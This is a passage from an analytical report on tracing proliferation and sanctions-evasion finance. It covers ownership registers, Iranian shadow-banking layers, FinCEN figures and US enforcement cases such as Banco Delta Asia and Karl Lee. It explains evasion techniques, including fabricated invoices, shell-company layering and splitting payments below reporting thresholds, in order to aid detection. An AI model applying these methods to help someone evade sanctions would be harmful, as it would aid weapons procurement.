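An accurate register of beneficial owners would make much of this work unnecessary. The United States set one up under the Corporate Transparency Act but has largely abandoned it. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes. Some foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, but only their non-American owners. FinCEN will also delete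 the information Americans have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The government argues that the costs fell mainly on honest people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security" (quoted in Bramwell, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). A group of state attorneys general has sued, and the case depends partly on how useful the data is for investigating fraud and financial crime. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting the data while the case continues, and it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun.

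Bessent is right that nearly all the companies are harmless, but the exemption depends on where a company was formed. A foreign buyer who forms a company in Delaware therefore has nothing to report, while one who registers a Hong Kong company to do business in Delaware may have to file a report. The register would not have exposed DHID's fronts, because none of the 22 was American. It could have helped more against networks that buy through American companies, as some chip smugglers have done.

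Elsewhere, most governments collect the information but restrict who can see it.

| Place | What companies must disclose | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Beneficial owners, to a national register | Authorities, and banks checking customers. The EU's top court ended general public access in 2022. Newer rules give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime |
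| United Kingdom | Anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or other significant control | Anyone, free of charge. New directors and owners have had to verify their identity since November 2025 |
| Hong Kong | Significant controllers, in a register that the company itself keeps | Law-enforcement officers. Anyone can buy filings that name directors and shareholders |
| United Arab Emirates | Beneficial owners, to the authority that licenses the company | Authorities only. The data is spread among the registrars of the emirates and many free zones |
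| Singapore | Controllers, to the national company registrar | Law enforcement and other public agencies. Anyone can buy a profile that names directors and shareholders |

Hong Kong's company registry has become harder for outsiders to search since C4ADS did its work. In filings made since October 2022, the public can no longer see directors' home addresses or full identity numbers, the details that best distinguish two people with the same name.

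All these registers rely heavily on what companies declare. Identity checks can confirm that a named owner exists, but not that he controls the company. An open register would have worked quite well against DHID, because its executives mostly used their own names or those of relatives and employees, but it would work less well against a network that paid strangers to sign.

### Companies and documents made with AI

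Generative AI could supply both the strangers and their paperwork. In the RUSI paper *Algorithms of Evasion*, Arnold (2026), a former member of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, argues that AI is enabling states to automate proliferation finance, which had been limited by human labour. The paper combines documented cases with forecasts, and the evidence for the two differs greatly.

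The best-documented case is that of North Koreans who work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, using AI to write job applications, invent online personas and alter their faces in live video interviews. Their work raises money for the state but doesn't involve procurement or shell companies. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent nearly $27 million to other criminals after a video call with AI-generated versions of senior officers. Banks have also sent FinCEN more reports of fraud involving suspected deepfakes, including fake identity documents.

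Arnold forecasts AI-run company networks in which software invents directors, files registrations, builds simple websites and makes small payments so that dormant companies look active. The software also designs chains of ownership across several countries to be as hard to trace as possible. Arnold sometimes describes this in the present tense, but gives no case of a proliferator doing it. Arnold also says that Iran is deploying AI to evade sanctions, but the specific Iranian examples involve cryptocurrency and older methods. FATF concluded in 2025 that the evidence on AI was "too nascent to draw conclusions".

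Front-company networks may be using AI agents, although no case has been published. The agents can already handle the clerical work, and a well-run network that used them would be hard to recognise. But clerical work was never a great obstacle for DHID, which could buy a company for about $1,100. AI would help such networks more by avoiding mistakes. Arnold recalls that errors in a ship's registration led UN investigators to evasion networks they hadn't known about.

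DHID's paperwork had a similar weakness. According to the complaint, its financial manager emailed two nearly identical coal invoices in March 2013, one dated 2008 and the other 2013. Prosecutors think DHID copied the older one to explain payments to a Singapore distributor of tobacco and liquor. An AI system could have written a new invoice that didn't resemble any other document.

If such tools spread, shared addresses, repeated wording and common directors will become less useful as evidence. Financial links should remain useful for longer, because even an invented company needs a bank account and someone to fund it before it can pay a supplier. AI can add intermediate accounts and vary the amounts, but each additional bank keeps a record.

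Investigators and banks are using AI too. Arnold describes Project Hertha, in which the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested whether AI could find suspicious patterns in retail payments. Detection of previously unseen criminal behaviour improved by 26%. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to procurement because retail payments are far more uniform than trade payments.

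Another of the bank's experiments, Project Aurora, found that analysing data from several institutions and countries together improves detection of money laundering. This finding is more relevant to front companies, whose accounts may be spread across many banks. DHID had accounts at 12 Chinese banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and no single bank saw them all. Privacy law often prevents banks from pooling such data. Arnold proposes a legal exemption that would let them combine records, with customers' names replaced by codes, to train systems to detect proliferation finance.

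## Following money through several layers: the Iranian networks

Iran's payment networks are much larger than DHID's. Sanctioned Iranian banks use private companies called rahbars, which manage thousands of shell companies abroad, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran Shadow Banking Facilitators*, an April 2026 press release. The rahbars work closely with Iran's exchange houses, licensed businesses that change currency and send money abroad for customers. American officials call this arrangement "shadow banking", a term economists normally use for lending by companies other than banks.

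### How an exchange house pays a foreign supplier

A rahbar works for a single Iranian bank, while an exchange house may serve several banks and oil exporters. Exchange houses also have their own front companies abroad, as the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Shadow Banking Networks Moving Billions in Foreign Currency* explains. An exchange house doesn't have to move much money across Iran's border, because it can match an exporter who has earned foreign currency with an importer who needs it.

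For example, a refinery in China owes an Iranian oil exporter the equivalent of $20 million, and a firm in Tehran wants to buy machine tools abroad for $3 million.

1. The refinery pays a Hong Kong company that the exchange house controls. The exchange house records that it owes the exporter $20 million.
2. The firm in Tehran gives the exchange house $3 million worth of rials.
3. The exchange house picks another of its shell companies, one with dollars in its account, and has it pay the toolmaker.
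4. The exchange house hands the rials to the exporter, which reduces its debt to $17 million.

Foreign banks have records of only the first and third steps. If the exchange house used different companies for those two steps, nothing in the payment messages connects them. The connection is in a ledger in Tehran, much like the records that DHID and KKBC kept.

A bank may ask what the $3 million is for, and brokers may fabricate invoices to answer, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime’s Global Clandestine Currency Networks* (2026) describes how the network of Iran's Shahr Bank does this. Once the network has chosen a shell company to receive money, the Dubai firm Alps International writes an invoice on that company's letterhead and arranges the payment through its account. Alps handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars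 in 2026.

The same office produces the invoice and arranges the payment, so the two will normally match, and a bank that compares them will find nothing wrong. Someone who could compare invoices from several supposedly unrelated companies would have a better chance of noticing a problem, because the office may reuse its templates.

Accurate ownership papers can also mislead a bank. Pedram Pirouzan, the owner of an exchange house known as Opal, and his partner registered many of Opal's front companies in their own names, but gave their nationality as Dominican. They had obtained citizenship of Dominica, a Caribbean island, by investing there. A bank that screened for Iranian nationals would have missed them, although a passport usually shows the holder's place of birth.

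Shuqun, a British company in the Shahr Bank network, transferred more than $70 million for Iranian oil through 2024. Its owner had two other British companies, which the U.S. Treasury designated along with it. Anyone who already suspected Shuqun could probably have found the other two within minutes on Britain's open company register, but it was harder to identify Shuqun as suspicious in the first place.

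### From U-turn transfers to gold

Until November 2008, American rules allowed dollar payments on behalf of Iranian banks through "U-turn" transfers, which passed through a bank in the United States but began and ended at non-Iranian foreign banks. Some banks, including ABN AMRO, hid Iranian names even then. After the US Treasury withdrew this exception, anyone paying in dollars on behalf of an Iranian bank generally had to keep Iran out of the payment message.

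Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian trader, used gold to get around sanctions on Iran. Iran held oil and gas earnings in accounts at Halkbank, a Turkish state bank, but sanctions restricted how it could use them. Zarrab's companies bought gold with the money, couriers took the gold to Dubai, and his associates sold it there for currency they could use on Iran's behalf. When the United States tightened its rules on gold in 2013, he turned to invoices for food that nobody shipped. American agents arrested him in 2016, and the following year he pleaded guilty and testified against a Halkbank executive.

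Moving money as gold leaves a gap in the bank records. They would show a gold purchase in Turkey and, some time later, a payment by a company in Dubai, but investigators need customs papers or a courier's testimony to connect the two.

Investigators can leave much of their evidence unused, as the bank records behind the case show. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, obtained more than 750,000 of these records through a freedom-of-information request. OCCRP's *By Suitcase And By Wire* (2020) uses them to trace about $1.25 billion that reached Bella Investments, a Dubai company that Zarrab co-owned, over four years. About half came from Russia, mostly in 2008, before he worked for Iran. The payment messages listed goods such as home appliances and dried fruit, which an investment company would not normally sell. A former courier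 for Zarrab said the company had no real business. Zarrab denied under oath ever laundering Russian money.

Turkish police had worked out much of Zarrab's system by 2013, but they didn't have these records and apparently didn't know about Bella. American investigators had the records and searched for Bella by name, but the company played almost no part in the prosecution.

The same records show why amounts are hard to follow from one company to the next. On 26 March 2008 a British Virgin Islands company called Seomest paid about $599,000 to Bella and $287,000 to another company, Protectron. Protectron sent almost $636,000 on to a third company, so at least $349,000 of that must have come from somewhere else. Once a company pools its receipts, an investigator can usually show who controlled the account, but not which deposit funded which payment.

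### FinCEN's analysis of 2024

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking*, published in October 2025, covers payments made in 2024 across many Iranian networks. FinCEN started with suspicious activity reports filed between February 2024 and July 2025, then added reports from American institutions on correspondent transactions from certain foreign institutions. It kept only transactions of $500,000 or more, a threshold based on earlier research into Iranian networks, and dropped any whose link to Iran it could not corroborate from bank reports and public sources.

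This left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, an average of $4.4 million each. All of the money passed through correspondent accounts at American banks.

| Group | Total sent or received | Share of all funds |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of company** | | |
| Likely shell companies | $5.0 billion | 56% |
| Oil companies with possible links to Iran | $4.0 billion | 44% |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% |
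| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% |
| Possible technology buyers | $413 million | 5% |
| **By location** | | |
| United Arab Emirates | $6.4 billion | 71% |
| Hong Kong | $4.8 billion | 53% |
| Singapore | $2.2 billion | 24% |
| United Kingdom | $540 million | 6% |
| Switzerland | $115 million | 1% |

The shares add up to 120% by type and 155% by location because a payment from an oil company to a shell company, for example, counts towards both groups. Shell companies sent $4.2 billion and received $4.3 billion, but about $3.4 billion went from one shell company to another and so appears in both figures. Counting those transfers once gives a total of about $5 billion rather than $8.5 billion.

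FinCEN calls a company a "likely" shell if it shows several signs of being one, such as no verifiable business, hardly any internet presence and an address shared with many other companies.

Just 166 companies linked to Iran conducted 95% of the activity, an average of more than $50 million each. The small number helps investigators, because a bank can search its records for 166 names in an afternoon, but an exchange house can replace a shell company as cheaply as DHID bought its own.

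### The route, layer by layer

The money comes from oil sales. Small independent refineries in China, known as "teapots", buy most of Iran's oil exports, but many of the payments in FinCEN's data come from oil traders in Singapore and the Emirates. In one of the largest flows, a Singapore oil company used an account at an American bank to send about $500 million to an oil company in the Emirates between January and November 2024. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, later designated the recipient as an Iranian front. The sender appears to be the subsidiary of a British oil company that FinCEN describes elsewhere in the analysis. FinCEN notes that such counterparties may not know whom they are dealing with.

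The next layer is a Hong Kong company, usually one that is probably a shell, with an account in mainland China. Chinese banks offer "non-resident accounts" to companies registered outside the mainland. These accounts handled 81% of the Hong Kong companies' funds, while accounts at banks in Hong Kong handled 14%. The company's filings are in Hong Kong, but its account statements are at a mainland bank and are hard to obtain with an American subpoena.

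Most of the Hong Kong companies' money then went to Dubai. In the first half of 2024, one Dubai shell received more than $400 million from three likely shells in Hong Kong. Ordinary onshore companies in Dubai, most of them likely shells, handled 58% of the funds that passed through the Emirates, though people often associate shell companies with the country's free zones, where foreigners can set up a business easily and with tax advantages.

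FinCEN gives separate totals for money received and money sent, and comparing them shows where the dollar trail begins and ends.

| Layer | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore companies, mostly oil traders | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Hong Kong companies, mostly likely shells | $1.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Emirati companies, mostly likely shells and oil traders | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
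| Possible technology buyers, mostly in Oman, Hong Kong and China | $0.4 billion | No total given |

The Hong Kong companies sent $3.1 billion more than they received. Part of the difference may be payments that were too small for the study or that no bank reported. But the U.S. Treasury also explains that Iran settles most of its oil sales in Chinese yuan, and that exchange houses convert the proceeds into more useful currencies. If a refinery pays a Hong Kong company in yuan through two mainland banks, no American bank has a record of the money until the company buys dollars and sends them to Dubai.

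Likely shell companies in the Emirates received about $3.1 billion but sent almost nothing that FinCEN could see, since oil and investment companies account for 99% of what Emirati firms sent. The shells may have paid in dirhams, moved the money between accounts at the same bank, or withdrawn it. In an earlier case, a front company for the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations arm retrieved oil revenue from accounts of Iran's central bank, and exchange dealers used forged documents to convert money into dollar banknotes in the Emirates, according to OFAC's *Currency Exchange Network Transferring Millions of Dollars to the IRGC-QF*.

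The last layer consists of companies that may buy technology for Iran. They received 87% of their money directly from Hong Kong. In this data, the same kind of Hong Kong shell sends money along two separate branches, one to Dubai and the other to the technology buyers.

One of those shells sent about $60 million to eight possible procurement companies in Oman and Qatar between January and May 2024. The correspondent bank has all eight names, so investigators could search for dollar payments from those companies to suppliers. FinCEN has already looked at payments by the possible procurement companies and found that they went almost exclusively to electronics and technology firms.

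Other companies in the data provided services to the oil trade. Shipping firms received most of their money from oil companies and sent about $93 million to law firms' escrow accounts to buy tankers. Investment firms in Britain and the Emirates may have given Iranian companies access to foreign markets, possibly including commodity futures.

### What the figures support

FinCEN's $9 billion includes only dollar payments that passed through American correspondent banks and that somebody reported, so it is not a complete count of Iran's payments. The U.S. Treasury estimates that the networks handle tens of billions of dollars' worth of trade a year. The $9 billion is not Iran's income either, and it counts some money more than once. If a Singapore trader pays $10 million to a Hong Kong shell, which forwards it to Dubai, the data includes $20 million.

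The selection is somewhat circular, because FinCEN identified shell companies partly by the addresses, counterparties and similar names they shared with companies already on the sanctions list. This is a sensible way to find more of a known network, but it is less likely to find a new one with different addresses and customers. The geographical pattern has a similar weakness. Payments connected with Hong Kong, Singapore or the Emirates make up 96% of the total, but banks already knew to watch those places and may have reported more payments from them.

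The analysis can't show how often banks noticed these payments on their own. On 6 June 2025 the US Treasury designated a large Iranian network and sent banks a new list of red flags. FinCEN accepted reports until July, so some may come from banks that searched their old payments for the new names.

FinCEN describes nearly every link to Iran as "potential". OFAC later designated several of the companies in FinCEN's examples, which makes those links more credible. But both agencies are part of the Treasury Department and may have relied on the same bank reports, so the designations are not independent confirmation.

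The $413 million procurement figure needs the most caution because it measures what the possible technology buyers received, and FinCEN gives neither a total for what they spent nor a list of goods. An Omani wholesaler that supplied laptops to Iranian shops could look much like one that supplied guidance chips to a missile factory. Both sales might violate American export controls, but only the chip sale would be proliferation financing.

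The $500,000 floor also excludes most component purchases. Even the maraging steel in the Pervez case, at about $260,000, would have fallen below it. The remaining transactions are mostly large instalments paid to procurement companies, before they divide the money among suppliers.

The $500,000 floor would exclude far fewer bulk purchases of expensive goods. At $35,000 each, 15 AI accelerators exceed it. A buyer could still split the payment, but 400 chips would require at least 29 instalments to stay below the floor, and so many similar payments to one distributor would themselves look odd.

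FinCEN has since extended the analysis and identified about $14.7 billion in potential Iranian activity from January 2025 to August 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). That is about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024. If the methods are comparable, the flow through American correspondent banks hardly changed.

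The sources of the money may have changed more. At least $2.6 billion came from banks in China over those 20 months, according to Christenson's *Treasury uncovers nearly $15B in possible Iranian shadow banking networks* (2026). In 2024 alone, likely shell companies sent $3.7 billion from accounts in mainland China. The networks might have moved to banks elsewhere, since $922 million came from Britain. But FinCEN found that their methods stayed relatively consistent, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury identifies $14.7 billion in potential Iran-linked activity* (2026), so the two analyses may count the Chinese payments differently.

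### The Zarringhalam brothers

In June 2025, the US Treasury designated a network belonging to three Iranian brothers, Mansour, Nasser and Fazlolah Zarringhalam. Qadi reports in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Iranian Shadow Banking Network Laundering Billions* that the Treasury designated more than 30 people and companies, including the brothers' relatives and managers of the family's businesses. The brothers allegedly laundered billions of dollars for Iran's oil exporters and military. Reuters could not find them for comment, according to Marine Link.

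The U.S. Treasury alleges that their exchange houses, Berelian and GCM, shared 11 front companies in Hong Kong, which moved the equivalent of hundreds of millions of dollars in dollars, euros and other currencies. Five more companies in the Emirates belonged to the network or worked for it. An investigator who finds one of the 11 has a lead to both exchange houses, but a payment from that company doesn't reveal which exchange house ordered it, let alone which customer in Iran.

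The same kinds of company can serve both oil sales and weapons purchases. In 2026 the U.S. Treasury designated a Hong Kong company in Iran's clandestine banking network that had also attempted transactions for weapons procurement. In an earlier case, which FinCEN includes in its analysis, two Hong Kong front companies bought turbine engines and other parts for Iran's Shahed-136 attack drones. Those purchases were worth millions of dollars, so at least some of the payments could have exceeded FinCEN's floor.

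### A7 and later steps

Iran can also use payment networks built by others. On 1 October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned A7, a network that people under American sanctions created to help Russia trade. Ilan Shor, a convicted fraudster, leads it. A7 uses "sub-agents", companies set up to make payments for sanctioned customers look like ordinary trade. Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guards have also used these companies, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026).

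A7 claimed in January 2026 to have handled 7.5 trillion roubles, or $91.5 billion. FinCEN found that the sub-agents processed more than $17 billion worldwide between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 had reason to exaggerate, and FinCEN may have missed some sub-agents. Neither figure shows how much of the money was Iranian.

Shared networks like this make the methods in FinCEN's 2024 analysis less effective. A sub-agent that mostly serves Russian importers has no Iranian owner and may have no counterparties on the Iran list. If only one in fifty of its payments is for an Iranian buyer, an analyst would probably classify the company as Russian. But investigators who obtain a sub-agent's records may find customers from several countries in them.

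OFAC designated A7 as a transnational criminal organisation. FinCEN proposed a rule that would prohibit fund transfers involving the sub-agents, and sent banks an alert on how to recognise them.

In August, FinCEN had already proposed to cut off the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, but the proposal had not taken effect by late November. Christenson reports that 103 companies with possible links to Iranian shadow banking made about $1.8 billion in transactions at those branches between January 2024 and June 2026. A bank with that many such customers could have compared their addresses, phone numbers and signatories from its own files, whereas none of DHID's banks could see its whole network.

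On 23 November 2026, the day FinCEN's newer analysis appeared, OFAC designated about two dozen more exchange houses, front companies and managers, including firms in the Emirates, Turkey and Hong Kong. The US Treasury says Iran's central bank oversees the whole system (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). If so, the bank's records would be the best single source on these payments, but no foreign investigator can subpoena them.

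### Barter and other payments outside the dollar system

Some of Iran's oil income never becomes a dollar payment. Two Iranians, Alireza Derakhshan and Arash Estaki Alivand, coordinated more than $100 million in purchases with cryptocurrency, according to JNS's *US Treasury sanctions individuals, entities linked to Iran’s ‘shadow banking’*. Cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record on a blockchain but don't involve a correspondent bank. The pair also used front companies in several countries, according to VOA, so investigators have some ordinary company records to search.

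Barter with China is a much larger gap. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal, citing current and former Western officials, described an arrangement in which Iran sends oil to China and Chinese companies build infrastructure in Iran. The Chinese oil buyer pays a financing company called Chuxin, which pays the contractors. Sinosure, China's state export insurer, insures the projects. Some of the officials said up to $8.4 billion passed through the arrangement in 2024.

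That is nearly as much as the $9 billion in FinCEN's analysis for the same year, but American correspondent banks would have had no record of it, because the buyer, Chuxin and the contractors can all use accounts in China and pay each other in yuan. Iran receives a finished airport or refinery instead of money, so it doesn't need an exchange house.

Barter of this kind is less useful for buying weapons components, because it gives Iran construction work, such as an airport, rather than money to pay a German supplier for machine tools. It could still help indirectly by paying for construction that would otherwise use up foreign currency. Contractors might also bring controlled equipment into Iran among their building supplies, although the officials don't suggest that they have.

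Analysts can estimate the size of these hidden flows by subtracting known payments from the value of Iran's oil exports. To estimate that value, they use satellite images and ship-tracking data to work out roughly how much oil leaves Iran, then multiply the volume by a discounted price. The remainder after subtraction went through yuan accounts, cryptocurrency, barter or unreported dollar transfers. The result is rough because Iran's discounts are uncertain and tankers often switch off their transponders, and it can't show which of those routes the money took or what Iran bought with it.

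## Acting on what has been traced: sanctions, seizure, prosecution or continued watching

Once investigators have connected a front company to a weapons programme, the US government can sanction the company, cut off a bank that serves it, seize its money, charge the people behind it, or keep watching without alerting its owners. It often combines these measures, and the order matters because a company that learns it has been traced can move its money within a day.

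| Action | Legal power | Standard of proof | Speed | What the target learns | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Executive Order 13382 | Reason to believe that the party meets the order's criteria | Weeks or months to prepare, then immediate | Which names the government knows | The target is out of reach but needs dollars, insurance or reputable suppliers |
| Cutting off a foreign bank | Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act | Reasonable grounds for concluding that the bank is a money-laundering concern | Other banks may react in days; a final rule can take more than a year | That the bank is no longer safe to use | Many illicit customers rely on one bank |
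| Seizing funds at a correspondent | Civil forfeiture law | Probable cause to seize; more likely than not to keep the money | Days, once a judge signs the warrant | Which accounts investigators have found | The target's bank abroad has an account in New York |
| Criminal charges | Sanctions, fraud and money-laundering laws | Probable cause to indict; beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Months or years | Nothing while the charges are sealed, then much of the evidence | An arrest is possible |
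| Watching | Intelligence and police powers | None to keep watching, though some searches need a court's approval | Open-ended | Nothing, unless somebody leaks | Agents can stop or spoil the goods, and much of the network is still unknown |

### Designation under Executive Order 13382

President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13382 in June 2005. It allows the government to freeze the American assets of anyone who has materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or who poses a risk of doing so. It also covers their supporters. Once OFAC adds a name to its list, American banks and companies need a licence to deal with that party. No judge has to approve the listing, and courts that review one later usually defer to the government.

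The order draws on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Belfer Center's *The Long Arm* explains that a designation can therefore provide the basis for a prosecution. Once OFAC has listed a Chinese trader, nearly any dollar payment he makes through New York without a licence is illegal, even one for office furniture. Prosecutors still have to prove that he acted knowingly, but they no longer have to prove what the goods were for.

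### Banco Delta Asia

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the US Treasury name a foreign bank as a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid American banks from holding correspondent accounts for it. In September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. A Treasury official called it a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government.

FinCEN (2005) needed only "reasonable grounds" to conclude that Banco Delta Asia was of primary money laundering concern. The Treasury must consult the Attorney General before it restricts correspondent accounts. If the bank sues, the government can show classified evidence to the judge in private, according to FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary Money Laundering Concern*. The bank may never learn what that evidence was.

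FinCEN had only proposed the ban and invited comments when depositors rushed to withdraw their savings. Macau's authorities took control of the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Banks elsewhere in Asia then closed or restricted their own North Korean accounts, although the United States hadn't acted against them. North Korean business earned them little, while losing a correspondent account in New York would have disrupted dollar payments for all their customers. The final rule of March 2007 made that danger explicit, because it also covered foreign banks that used their American accounts to serve Banco Delta Asia indirectly.

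American banks had until 18 April 2007 to close any accounts they held for it, according to the regulator of national banks (OCC, 2007). The deadline came almost 19 months after the original finding and long after most of the damage had happened.

The measure also disrupted nuclear negotiations. North Korea agreed in principle to give up its weapons in September 2005, just after the Treasury's announcement. It then boycotted the talks over the frozen money, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. The dispute delayed the negotiations by about a year, but blaming the freeze for the test would go too far, since North Korea had already declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons.

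In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut its Yongbyon reactor within 60 days, and the United States promised to settle the banking dispute. *U.S. Treasury Finalizes Rule Cutting Off Banco Delta Asia* (Zagaris, 2007) describes how American officials decided on 19 March to release the $25 million. By then commercial banks were afraid to handle the money. It reached North Korea only in June, through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia, and the reactor closed in July, three months late.

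The episode shows how hard it is to reverse such a measure, even when the government wants to. Stanley Au, the owner of Delta Asia Group, petitioned FinCEN to rescind the rule and said he had always been willing to fix the bank's controls. FinCEN did not withdraw the rule until 2020.

### The charges against Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, better known as Karl Lee, ran a metals company called LIMMT in the Chinese port of Dalian. According to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023), he supplied Iran's missile programme with graphite, gyroscopes, accelerometers and high-strength steel. China had little interest in extraditing him, so American officials tried nearly every other measure.

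OFAC listed LIMMT in 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, though a later indictment gives the year as 2009. On 7 April 2009 the United States also sanctioned Lee, and the Manhattan district attorney charged him with 118 counts over his use of New York banks. The announcement, reposted by Criminal Law Library Blog, lists aliases including Sunny Bai and David Li for Lee and Blue Sky Industry for his company.

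Lee kept trading through front companies. Federal prosecutors allege that from 2006 to 2014 he used them for more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth about $8.5 million. That averages roughly $50,000 per transaction, far below the minimum in FinCEN's study of Iranian shadow banking.

Many of his front companies used LIMMT's address or a close variant of it, so after 2006 a bank that compared addresses as well as names could have found some of them.

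In April 2014 federal prosecutors announced seven charges, including sanctions violations, money laundering and fraud. The government took several other steps on the same day:

- The FBI and prosecutors disclosed that they had seized more than $6,895,000.
- OFAC listed eight more front companies.
- The Commerce Department put nine of Lee's Chinese suppliers on the Entity List.
- The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

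Announcing everything at once gave Lee less time to move money or warn his suppliers. But the listings covered less of the network than they appeared to. According to King's College London, Chinese company databases suggest that the eight "entities" were only four companies.

### How the seizure worked

Lee's front companies held their money at banks in China, where American agents couldn't seize it, but those banks had dollar accounts in New York. American law allows the government to take money from such an account if there is probable cause to believe the foreign bank holds forfeitable funds for a customer.

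Suppose one of Lee's companies had $1 million at a bank in Dalian.

1. Investigators show a judge payment records that connect the company's account to sanctions violations, and the judge issues a warrant.
2. The government takes $1 million from the Dalian bank's account in New York. It doesn't have to show that those particular dollars ever belonged to Lee's company.
3. The Dalian bank can recover its loss by taking $1 million from the company's account in China.
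4. Prosecutors file a civil case to keep the money. The company can contest it in an American court, but it would have to explain its business there.

Judges signed the warrants against Lee's companies in December 2013 and April 2014, the first of them four months before the public announcement. Prosecutors did not accuse any of the banks of wrongdoing. A 2020 complaint in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia shows the same method. It covers funds that the government had already taken from correspondent banks and placed in its own account.

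The amount seized from Lee's front companies was about four-fifths of the value of all the dollar transactions in the indictment, and probably far more than his profit on them. It doesn't show what share of his wealth he lost, because he may also have taken payment in yuan or other currencies.

Export Law Blog questioned whether prosecuting Lee added anything once the government had his money. The indictment published a list of his front companies, which gave banks and suppliers names to check. The charges also made it risky for him to visit any country that might extradite him. But they didn't lead to a trial, and prosecutors had to reveal part of what they knew.

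### What Lee's network did next

Lee's main graphite company, Sinotech Dalian, was among those OFAC listed in 2014. Alibaba removed the company from its online marketplace only seven months later, in November, according to Project Alpha's *The great takedown* (2014).

*Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) used Chinese court papers, company registers and trade data to follow the network after the seizure. Its shell companies changed their officers and owners, and Lee appears to have registered shares in the name of his dead mother. But the main people, the physical assets and the companies' Chinese names stayed the same, so a search in Chinese could still connect companies whose English names had changed.

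In 2015 and 2016 the network also sued Chinese companies for lost profits after they declined to complete sales to it. Some had declined after local export-control officials intervened. Liu thinks the network may have been trying to recoup its losses, which would suggest that the seizure hurt it financially.

Lee may have gone to prison in China in 2019, but the evidence is circumstantial. Undercover journalists spoke to a neighbour who said Lee was in jail and to Lee's older brother, who couldn't reach him. Arnold and Salisbury (2023), in *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, think the likely reason was a secret deal between Washington and Beijing. They conclude that the American measures made Lee substantially poorer and disrupted some of his business, but did not put him in prison.

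Sinotech Dalian kept operating, and in 2023 American prosecutors charged one of its employees, Xiangjiang Qiao, with arranging to sell Iran isostatic graphite, a dense material used in rocket nozzles. *Sealed Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023) describes payments of $6,255 in 2020 and $8,840 in 2021 from a New York account to Lexing International Trade, a front that researchers hadn't previously identified.

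*Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) treats the buyer as "undoubtedly" the Revolutionary Guards or Iran's state missile organisation. But the indictment calls the buyer only a "purported Iranian entity" and says Qiao "believed" that the graphite was going to Iran. This wording, and the buyer's payment from New York, would fit an undercover purchase by American agents. If it was one, the case shows that the company was still willing to sell to Iran, but not that any of this graphite got there.

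### Arrests abroad

Prosecutors often hesitate to charge people in other countries. The Belfer Center found that they worry about failing to obtain extradition or a conviction, and that charges are much harder to withdraw than to file. Many extradition treaties apply only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. The treaty with Singapore, for example, dates from 1935 and does little to cover export controls.

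One alternative is to lure the suspect to a place where the police can arrest him, though Lee was careful about where he travelled. In a counterfeit microchip case, undercover agents bought altered parts from a Chinese dealer and arrested him in 2015 when he came to the United States to complete a larger deal.

An arrest may also leave most of the network in place. American agents caught Nicholas Kaiga, who was sending export-controlled aluminium tubes from Belgium to Iran through companies in the Emirates and Malaysia. They couldn't reach the man who controlled those companies, apparently from Iran, and he remained free to find another middleman.

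Diplomacy can also undo a prosecution. In 2016 the United States released seven Iranian prisoners and dropped charges against 14 other people, in what it called an exchange for Americans held in Iran. One of the 14 had obtained more than 1,000 pressure transducers for Iran's nuclear programme, while a Chinese middleman in the same scheme stayed in an American prison.

### When to keep watching

Suppose investigators discover a Hong Kong company that buys one batch of missile guidance chips a month for Iran. If OFAC sanctions the company, the buyers may need two months to set up another, so the sanctions stop about two batches. If investigators wait six months, they may identify the person who sets up the companies and the account that funds them all. But six more batches will reach Iran unless agents intercept or sabotage them.

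The Karni case shows how agents can reduce the risk of letting a shipment go ahead, because the manufacturer disabled the switches first. This works with one willing supplier but is much less practical if a network buys ordinary electronics from dozens of distributors.

Watching can go on for too long. Western agencies had years of warning about Khan before they moved against his network in 2003. Waiting helped them uncover the Libyan project, but in the meantime Khan's other customers received technology that seizures could not recover.

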